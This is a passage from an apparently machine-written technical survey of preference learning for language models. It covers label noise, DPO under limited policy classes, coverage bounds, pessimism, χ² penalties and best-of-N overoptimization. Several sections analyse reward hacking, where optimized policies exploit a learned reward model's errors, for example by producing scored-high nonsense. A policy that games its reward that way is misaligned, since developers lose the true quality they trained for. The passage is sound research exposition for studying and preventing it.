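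Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate against a chosen opponent is the only measure of a policy that respects both people's preferences and how often each response occurs. They allow an increasing transformation of each preference probability. Their argument doesn't settle the choice between the Borda winner and the equilibrium policy, because both maximize a win rate. The Borda winner does best against a response drawn at random from the set, while the equilibrium policy faces an opponent that is also optimized to win. They also report that methods that optimize win rate directly do worse in practice than theory suggests, because win rate is hard to optimize, and that how well training went predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

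Borda is a reasonable choice for a developer with a fixed, sensible set of alternatives, especially if the aim is compromise. The case for it is weaker if the set contains many poor responses or near-copies, because these can determine which response wins. Neither method recovers the strength of people's preferences.

### Random and systematic errors

Some conflicting labels are mistakes. Suppose annotators press the wrong button at rate ε, regardless of which responses they are comparing. If people truly prefer one response with probability p, the labels favor it with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p, as with flipped class labels. With ε = 0.2, a 90 percent preference becomes 74 percent, and the fitted reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. No gap can exceed 1.39, because the labels never agree more than 80 percent of the time. The gaps are also no longer additive. If three responses are spaced a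 true gap of 1 apart, each gap of 1 becomes 0.57, but the gap of 2 between the first and third becomes 0.99 instead of 1.14. Random flips therefore make the Bradley-Terry model misspecified even if it describes people's real preferences exactly.

A flexible model still recovers the same order if comparisons are sampled evenly and flipped with a probability ε below 1/2. The flips apply the same increasing function to every average win rate, so they don't change the Borda order. This guarantee doesn't extend to linear rewards, as Long and Servedio showed for classifiers using four examples.

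Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the scale as well. If L is the loss on the recorded label and L_rev the loss with the winner and loser exchanged, they train on

[(1 − ε)L − εL_rev]/(1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the clean label. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalization, and with good data coverage, the bound on the shortfall in reward grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. Offsetting this takes about 2.8 times as much data at ε = 0.2 and about 25 times as much at ε = 0.4. The method requires a value for ε, which is chosen by cross-validation. The corrected logistic loss also has no lower limit, so a flexible model can keep lowering it by widening the score gap on pairs that appear only once.

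Mistakes are usually more common on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is and how far apart the model scores them. If the estimated rate is above 1/2, training can reverse the label. However, swapping the two responses doesn't change the features used to estimate the rate. The length features, for example, are the average length and the absolute difference in length, so the method can learn that people often err when one response is much longer, but not that they err in favor of the longer one.

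A systematic bias of that kind is a different problem because it changes the target. Suppose an accurate answer has a true reward of 1 and a flattering one 0, but annotators respond to flattery as if it were worth 1.5 points. They then prefer the flattering answer 62 percent of the time. The labels exactly follow the Bradley-Terry formula for a reward that includes the 1.5-point bonus, so a consistent loss recovers that reward. More data from the same annotators only makes the estimate more precise. The developer can't separate the bonus from the true reward using these comparisons alone, and needs outside evidence, such as fact-checking or judgments from people who don't share the bias.

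Errors can also be confused with disagreement. If everyone prefers A to B and 40 percent of labels are flipped at random, the data show the same 60–40 split as if 40 percent of people preferred B. Applying the correction of Chowdhury and colleagues with ε = 0.4 would give the same result in both cases, that everyone prefers A, and would erase the real minority in the second. Asking the same people twice can distinguish the two cases. With independent random flips, they would repeat their answer only 52 percent of the time, while people with settled but different preferences would nearly always repeat it.

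## Direct preference optimization with a limited policy class

A sufficiently flexible reward model recovers the true reward if it is trained on unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula for that single reward. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons and can fail even under these conditions, because its result depends on which policies the network can represent.

### From a reward to a policy and back

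Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) adds up the numerator over all responses, so that the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, we can rewrite the objective for any policy π as

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r).

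The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π_r.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its optimal policy,

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x),

and the last term is the same for every response to a prompt. It therefore cancels in the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π_r. If a person prefers a to b, the loss is

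−log σ(β log(π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)) − β log(π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x))).

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. That quantity is the policy's implicit reward.

The derivation takes π_r as the solution because it is the best of all possible distributions, which assumes an unrestricted policy class. If the network can't represent π_r, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_r), and that policy's log-ratios no longer equal the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt, but the network may be unable to represent that policy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses, far more than the number of parameters in any network.

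Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO matches two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it, only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Suppose the reference policy gives response *a* 10 percent probability and response *b* 90 percent, the reward for *a* is 1 point higher, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives *a* only 23 percent, although people prefer it 73 percent of the time. This is a useful warning about poor reference policies, but it applies equally to both methods. With unlimited data, DPO also gives *a* 23 percent. The methods differ in the paper's argument because it treats *a* as the winner of every comparison, which makes DPO widen the gap between the two responses without limit. A reward model fitted to those labels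 would also widen the gap between their rewards without limit.

### A projection weighted by comparison counts

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds when no policy in the class has the true reward as its implicit reward. With unlimited data, it picks the policy that minimizes

Σ n(a, b) · KL(P_true(a beats b) ‖ P_π(a beats b)),

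where n(a, b) is the number of times people compared a with b, and P_π is the choice probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express, and the counts determine the direction of the projection. If the true reward is in the set, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise they do, just as the best straight line through a curve depends on where the data lie.

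Their example has one prompt and three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are θ, −θ and 0, up to a shared constant. This puts c exactly halfway between a and b, although c is really the worst of the three. No θ can fit all the pairs:

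| Pair | True reward gap | Gap in implicit reward | θ that fits this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a minus b | −1 | 2θ | −0.5 |
| a minus c | 1 | θ | 1 |
| b minus c | 2 | −θ | −2 |

Suppose people compare a with b 5 times, b with c 5 times and a with c 50 times. The comparisons of a with c dominate the loss and raise θ to 0.40. Raising a's probability in this class means lowering b's, so DPO makes b, the best response, the least likely one. The table compares this result with alternatives. The policies in the last two rows maximize the KL-penalized objective at β = 1.

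| Policy | θ | Probabilities of a, b, c | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.0 |
| DPO, counts of 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.895 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |
| Best policy in the class | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 |
| Best of all distributions | none | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 1.58 |

With the unbalanced counts, DPO ends up with a worse policy than the one it started from. More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact choice probabilities, and multiplying every count by a million gives the same θ. The labels contain no errors beyond the randomness that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, people compare every pair, and the reference policy gives every response a reasonable probability. Changing β wouldn't help either, because it rescales θ without changing its sign.

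The failure requires a strong imbalance in the comparison counts. With 5 comparisons for each of the other pairs, θ becomes positive only when people compare a with c more than about 18 times. With equal counts, this policy class always shifts probability toward the better of a and b, whatever the three rewards are. But developers who reuse public preference data have little control over the counts and can't easily tell which pairs matter for their network.

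### Offsets for what the policy can't express

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets can then account for the parts of the true reward that the policy can't express. Left unrestricted, they could explain all the comparisons by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore permits only offsets that wouldn't change the result of two-stage training if someone added them to the reward. For a policy that stays close to the reference, these are the offsets that satisfy

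Σ π_ref(y) · δ(y) · ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

In the example, the gradient is 1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for c, so a and b must have the same offset. The gap between a and b then depends only on θ, which gives θ = −0.5. Setting the offset for a and b 1.5 points above c's matches the other two gaps exactly. Every pair now fits, so the counts no longer affect the result, and the average reward is 1.20 in both cases.

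That is still short of the 1.42 attainable in the class, because the guarantee for AuxDPO holds only when β is large. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, close to the best value of −0.053.

Gopalan and colleagues also compared DPO and AuxDPO on language models. Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 25.4 percent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Training on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, raised its score to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6 percent with DPO and 52.0 percent with AuxDPO. In a separate test of how often models favored the correct or preferred response, AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test set and training data.

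The theory may not explain these gains. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than there are responses in the training data. If the responses' gradients are linearly independent, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint on those data, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The implementation for large models enforces the constraint loosely, one small batch at a time, and deliberately keeps the offsets away from zero. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trained, which fits the theory better. The language-model tests didn't include two-stage training, so they don't show whether AuxDPO matches it.

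### A reward model can be limited too

Two-stage training with a perfect reward model would find the best policy in the class, which has an average reward of 1.42. Suppose instead that the reward model can only give a, b and c scores of t, −t and 0. Fitting it to the unbalanced comparisons minimizes the same loss as DPO, so t is 0.40, and the best policy for those scores is the bad one that DPO found. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy and the policy class contains the optimum for the fitted reward.

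Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods when the two classes differ. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimum | Both methods find it | DPO is at least as good |
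| Policy class doesn't contain it | Two-stage training is at least as good | Either can be better |

Two examples show how much DPO and two-stage training can differ. In both, responses a and b have a reward of 1, c has a reward of 0, the counts are equal, and β = 0.1. In the first, the policy has the single parameter θ. DPO leaves all three responses at one third because a and b push θ in opposite directions with equal strength. Two-stage training with the true reward puts nearly all the probability on a or on b, and almost none on c. In the second, the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model is limited to scores of t, −t and 0 for a, b and c. It learns t = 0, so two-stage training leaves the policy uniform, while DPO finds the optimum.

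Online DPO, which collects new comparisons on the current policy's responses, doesn't always improve on ordinary DPO when the policy class is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a case where it performs just as badly. But when the reward model and policy share the same limits, online DPO can outperform both ordinary DPO and RLHF.

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using a public reward model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Two-stage training beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but did worse when only the reward model was limited. It also did worse when both were limited, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model.

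### Why the policy may be harder to learn

A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model has to choose each token before it knows what will follow. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, with β = 1. The reference policy goes on to answer correctly 80 percent of the time after one opening word and 20 percent of the time after another. The optimal policy multiplies the first word's probability relative to the second's by

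(0.8e + 0.2)/(0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 1.8.

DPO has to learn such adjustments for every partial response, while a reward model only has to recognize a correct answer.

Shi and colleagues show that DPO can need more data than learning a reward model, even when both the reward model and the policy are flexible enough. In a two-token task where the first token's reward depends on only k of d features, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d/n with n comparisons, while DPO's shrinks no faster than d/n for large n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, the difference is a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. But the faster rate requires searching for the few features that matter, which is generally slow. For a computationally efficient method, they guarantee only √(k log d/n), which is no better than d/n for the values of n where their lower bound on DPO's error applies.

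Swamy and colleagues ran experiments on summarizing online posts that suggest the difference matters in practice. They gave the reward model and the policy the same architecture, starting checkpoint and human comparisons. For two-stage training, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this clearly beat running DPO directly on the human comparisons, although the equivalence theorem predicts a tie. Both methods used DPO, so a difference between optimizers can't explain the result.

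Their explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognize than to write, so a reward model learns from the comparisons more quickly than a policy does. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation. They also tried two tasks where recognizing a good answer should be about as hard as producing one. In the first, the summaries were two words long, and a further round of training against a reward model raised the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, summaries were scored by word overlap with a particular human-written summary, so a reward model could predict the score only by knowing that summary. The further training brought no improvement there.

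More comparisons should eventually close the gap if it comes from a shortage of data, but not if it comes from a limited policy class. Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data. They suggest that summarization needs far more comparisons than they had. The result is also consistent with a limited policy class, because a network's scores and its log-probabilities may not be able to express the same rewards even when they share an architecture.

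## Policies that leave the reward model's training data

Suppose a reward model scores 399 of every 400 responses from the reference policy with no error. The other one is fluent nonsense with a true reward of 0, but the model gives it the top score of 1. The root-mean-square error is only 0.05. A developer who samples 4 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one gets nonsense about 1 percent of the time, but with 1,000 samples this rises to 92 percent.

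Both developers use the same reward model, but the optimizer determines which of the reward model's errors matter. This is a harder kind of covariate shift than the spam filter's, because it moves toward inputs that the reward model scores too high.

### The coverage bound

Let e be the reward model's error on a response, its score minus the true reward, and let ε be the root-mean-square of e on the training data. Let w be the number of times more often the policy produces a response than the training data contain it. As in importance weighting, we can write the policy's average error as a weighted average over the training data, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then splits it into two factors:

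E_π[e] = E_train[w · e] ≤ √E_train[w²] · √E_train[e²].

The second factor is ε. Since w averages 1 over the training data, the average of w² is 1 + χ², where χ² = E_train[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's distribution from the training distribution. This gives the bound that Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*:

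|proxy objective − true objective| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · ε.

Both objectives can include a KL penalty, which cancels in the difference. The factor √(1 + χ²) is the coverage coefficient, C. It is 1 if the policy's responses have the same distribution as the training data, and it grows as the policy favors responses that are rare in that data. If the prompts change too, C is at most the product of one coefficient for the prompts and another for the policy. For example, coefficients of 2 and 1.5 give a C of at most 3.

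The bound requires χ² to be finite, so it doesn't cover a policy that can produce outputs that had no chance of appearing in the training data. It also requires a value for ε, which Tang and colleagues note typically can't be observed from comparisons.

### The calculation for best-of-N

For best-of-N we can compute C exactly. Rank the reference policy's responses by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. If there are no ties, best-of-N selects that response N·u^(N−1) times as often as the reference policy produces it. The average of the square is

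∫₀¹ N² u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1),

or roughly N/2. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the corresponding χ² divergence, (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is smaller by exactly 1. The table uses ε = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| N | Coverage coefficient | Bound on the gap | Actual gap in the nonsense example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
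| 4 | 1.51 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 2.87 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 7.09 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

Rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative from about N = 800. An average error of 0.05 on ordinary responses therefore can't rule out a disaster at N = 1,000, and the last column shows that one is possible. But best-of-1,000 could also be harmless. If the reward model overrated every response by exactly 0.05, ε would be the same, but the gap would stay at 0.05 for every N, and best-of-N would still pick the response with the highest true reward. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to know which responses the errors fall on.

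### From the gap to regret

A small gap means that the proxy reports the policy's quality accurately, but the policy may still be much worse than the best one available. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the one that maximizes the proxy. As with predicted costs, the regret of π̂ is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates π* plus the amount by which it overrates π̂. Applying the coverage bound to each gives

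regret ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) · ε.

The first term matters because a reward model can also underrate good responses. If the rare response in the opening example were brilliant but the model scored it 0, best-of-N would never select it, however many samples it drew.

The developer has little control over C(π*), which depends on the data and on what the best policy is. But C(π̂) also depends on the optimizer, and a developer who knows nothing about π̂ in advance has to assume that the data cover every policy the optimizer might choose. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call this all-policy concentrability. Single-policy concentrability is a weaker requirement, that the data cover only the policy we want to compete with. Pessimism is the usual way to make this weaker requirement sufficient.

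### Pessimism

A pessimistic developer subtracts the uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 0.7, give or take 0.05. Another has an estimated reward of 0.9, give or take 0.5, because it hardly appears in the data. The second answer has the higher estimate, but the pessimist chooses the first because 0.65 is higher than 0.4.

If every true reward lies within its stated range, the pessimist's regret is at most twice the uncertainty about the best answer. The chosen answer's true reward is at least its own lower limit, which is at least the best answer's lower limit. That limit is at most two uncertainties below the best answer's true reward. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the other answers. If the second answer is the best, though, the bound allows a regret of up to 1.

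*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a pessimistic algorithm for rewards that are linear in known features. The algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, computes the set of weights that are plausible given the comparisons, and chooses the policy whose worst-case reward over that set is highest. With d features and n comparisons, its regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) if the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. The paper also constructs a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's regret falls as 1/√n. Such an example requires data that barely cover some responses, because maximum likelihood would otherwise recover the reward.

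Nobody can compute the set of plausible weights exactly for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, like the one in InstructGPT, serves as a rough substitute. Whether this works depends on how strongly the penalty discourages rare responses.

### A penalty that grows with the possible error

If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Huang and colleagues show that adding a χ² penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

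The χ² penalty also fits the coverage bound. Suppose the developer chooses π̂ to maximize proxy reward minus β·C(π)². The proxy can overrate π̂ by at most ε·C(π̂), but π̂ also pays a penalty of β·C(π̂)². However large C(π̂) is, the first quantity exceeds the second by at most ε²/(4β). Because no policy has a higher penalized score than π̂, it follows that

regret ≤ ε·C(π*) + β·C(π*)² + ε²/(4β).

The right side no longer contains C(π̂). With β = ε/(2C(π*)), it equals 2ε·C(π*), which is 0.2 if ε = 0.05 and the best policy's coefficient, C(π*), is 2. A KL penalty doesn't give this result, because the KL divergence can be small while C is huge.

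An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference. It has four responses and 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one nearly all the rest of the time. It gives each of the other two with a probability of 1 in 2,000. The developer knows that one of these rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. There is a 13.5 percent chance that neither appears in any comparison. The developer then can't tell from the data which is better, and the fitted reward may swap their values. If it does, the KL penalty at β = 0.05 leads to a policy that gives the rare worthless response 96 percent of the time and has an average reward of 0.02. Adding the χ² penalty cuts the response's frequency to 0.5 percent and raises the average reward to 0.50.

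Raising β to 0.145 would mostly fix the KL penalty here, giving an average reward of 0.47. The paper's general claim therefore depends on a more elaborate construction in which no value of β works.

Huang and colleagues add the χ² penalty to DPO by changing one term. Their method, χPO, replaces log(π/π_ref) in DPO's loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Its guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry choices, implicit rewards within a known range, and a policy class that contains the optimum for the new penalty, so χPO still has DPO's problem with limited policy classes. The bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), because comparisons give little information about large differences in reward. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences don't come from a single underlying reward, data that covers one good policy is no longer enough for any method.

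Under Bradley-Terry, or whenever a reward model with error ε is given, no method can guarantee regret much below 2ε·C(π*). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any way of using the reward model, some cases have regret of at least ¼ε·C(π*), provided the coefficient C(π*) is at least 4. Best-of-N can match the best possible rate if N is well chosen and no response is much more common under π* than under the reference policy, but it does worse with larger N. The paper's alternative samples many responses and accepts or rejects each one so that the output follows a χ²-penalized policy, which keeps extra samples from causing overoptimization.

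*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) rightly objects that χ² appears in these results only because they measure the reward model's error by its square, and that there is no prior reason to prefer it to other divergences. If the errors average zero and large ones are as rare as in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05 · √(2·KL). For best-of-1,000, where the KL divergence is 5.9, this bound is 0.17, compared with 1.12 using χ². KL is therefore an adequate measure when large errors are extremely rare, but in the nonsense example one response in 400 is off by 20 standard deviations.

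### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Many proxies aren't estimates of the true reward. A traffic planner might use average speed as a proxy for short commutes, though the two have different units. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires only that the proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r on the behavior of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

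To derive their bound, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz argument, a new policy can raise the average remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations. Take best-of-N with r = 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores. Best-of-4 raises the proxy by 1.03 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of 0.59. The guaranteed gain peaks at 0.71 when N = 9, and by N = 100 the bound no longer rules out a loss. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the true gain at N = 100 is in fact 2.26, so here too the worst case is far from the typical one.

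A developer who knows r can check whether the right side of the bound is positive. If it is, the true reward has improved. Estimating r requires measuring the true reward, but only on the base policy's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that no such bound can guarantee in general that an improvement is possible.

For tasks with many steps, χ² has to compare both how often the two policies reach each situation and how they act in it. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step, because the proxy counted its cost, led to dangerous glucose levels. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, each with the best penalty strength. For the chatbot, the true reward came from a larger reward model. Each chatbot response is a single step, so the two kinds of penalty are the same.

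| Training | Insulin dosing (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 | not applicable |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | not applicable |

For insulin, the results changed a lot with what the penalty compares and only a little with the choice between KL and χ². For the chatbot, χ² outperformed KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

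### Fresh labels

The repairs so far keep the policy near the data, but a developer can instead move the data toward the policy, as Tang and colleagues advise. If half of the labeled responses come from the current policy, w can't exceed 2, so C is at most √2. With an error of 0.05 on the combined data, the gap is then at most 0.07, even for best-of-1,000. If only a tenth come from the current policy, C is at most √10 and the gap is at most 0.16. In the nonsense example, annotators would see the problem at once, because 92 percent of the responses from the current policy would be nonsense.

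This guarantee assumes that the reward model's error is 0.05 on the new mixture, which requires refitting the model and having annotators who can judge the new responses. It also applies only to the policy that supplied those responses, and the policy changes again once the developer optimizes against the refitted model.

### Why offline DPO needs wider coverage

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples from the policy it is training. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO therefore needs the data to cover every policy, while training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning needs coverage only of policies within some KL divergence of the reference policy.

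Suppose the reference policy nearly always gives one of two ordinary responses and gives a third, gibberish, with probability 10⁻²⁰. Let β = 0.1, and suppose that DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is too low by 0.05 for both ordinary responses. Each then has e^(−0.5), or 61 percent, of the probability it should have. Probabilities must sum to 1, so the remaining 39 percent goes to gibberish. The implicit reward for gibberish is then about 4.5, although true rewards differ by at most 1. This error hardly affects the training loss because the data almost never contain gibberish.

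A reward model whose scores lie between 0 and 1 can't cause this error. It can make gibberish at most e¹⁰ times as likely relative to another response, which leaves its probability below 10⁻¹⁵. Reinforcement learning also computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so the penalty would increase if the policy produced gibberish. Song and colleagues show that if scores lie between −R′ and R′, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β. This bound is an advantage over DPO but not a strong guarantee by itself, because policies that satisfy it can still produce some responses exponentially more often than the reference policy does.

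Shared features can make up for missing data. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, people compare only the first two, and the policy's log-probabilities must be evenly spaced. With β = 1, DPO gives the responses probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 percent. Both compared responses become less likely, and the best response becomes more likely even though it was never compared. Developers often see DPO lower the probability of preferred and rejected responses together. That drop is desirable here, but it would be a sign of overoptimization in the example with two rare responses, and the training data look the same in both cases.

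Song and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO and computes it on fresh samples, which need no labels. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4 to 50.5 percent and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Its win rate was still lower than those published for reinforcement learning with a reward model.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

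The coverage bound applies to the policy that training ends with, and it is tightest when the reward model has zero error. But training also has to reach a good policy in reasonable time, and it can take longer with an accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. If the policy's usual responses all have nearly the same score, these probabilities change slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses. Cutting V to a thousandth of its value therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large.

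Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, puts no lower limit on V. A model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the common responses almost equal scores. Razin and colleagues prove that training a policy with such a model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but gives a very high score to one good response. They put all reward models on the same scale before comparing them, because multiplying all the scores by ten would raise V a hundredfold. Rescaling helps less if a model separates rare responses widely and common ones hardly at all. Since V depends on the policy, the best reward model for one chatbot may be a poor one for another.

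The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong public reward model as the true reward. Five of the other reward models learned from different mixtures of comparisons. A sixth kept the true reward's ranking but compressed the differences between scores.

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, only comparisons of the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
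| Learned, no comparisons of the policy's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True ranking with compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward itself | 0.256 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. The negative correlation for accuracy may not generalize, because the sample is small and includes one model designed to be accurate and slow. In another test, a public reward model with high variance but low accuracy produced the largest gains in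 its own score without a matching gain in true reward.

Variance matters much less for best-of-N, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. It also matters less in long training runs. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the learned models lost their early lead because, with more training, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

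## Hard optimization against a learned reward

The highest score among many options tends to overstate that option's true value, even if every score is right on average. If 100 responses have true rewards drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds an independent standard normal error to each, the highest score averages about 3.5, but the response with that score has an average true reward of about 1.8. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows that when all the options are equally good, the highest score is too high by an average of about 0.85 standard deviations with 3 options and about 2 with 30.

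Optimizing harder still pays in this example. With 10,000 responses, the highest score averages about 5.4 and the winner's true reward about 2.7. Gao and colleagues give the general formula for normal rewards and errors that average zero:

expected true reward at score s = s · Var(true reward)/(Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

This always rises with s. Independent noise of this kind can explain why a policy falls short of its score, but not why further optimization makes the policy worse.

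### Scores that allow for their own error

The disappointment disappears if the developer replaces each score with the posterior mean, the expected true reward given the data and a prior belief about rewards. In the first example, this halves every score. The same response still scores highest, and its adjusted score of about 1.8 is correct on average.

When some scores are noisier than others, the adjustment can also change which response ranks first. Suppose one response scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and another scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2. With a standard normal prior, their posterior means are 1.6 and 0.6, so the first response is the better choice.

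If the proxy is the posterior mean of the true reward, r̂(y) = E[r(y) | data], then more optimization never lowers the expected true reward. When the optimizer chooses y using only the data, the expected true reward of its choice given the data is r̂(y) by definition. Averaged over data sets, any policy's expected true reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward, so raising one raises the other by the same amount. This holds only if the prior is correct and the optimizer has no further information about the rewards.

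A decline therefore requires a proxy with errors that its score doesn't reflect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the errors average zero at every level of true reward. True rewards are standard normal. The proxy adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps only the responses with proxy scores above some cutoff.

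| Score cutoff | Share of responses kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.32 |

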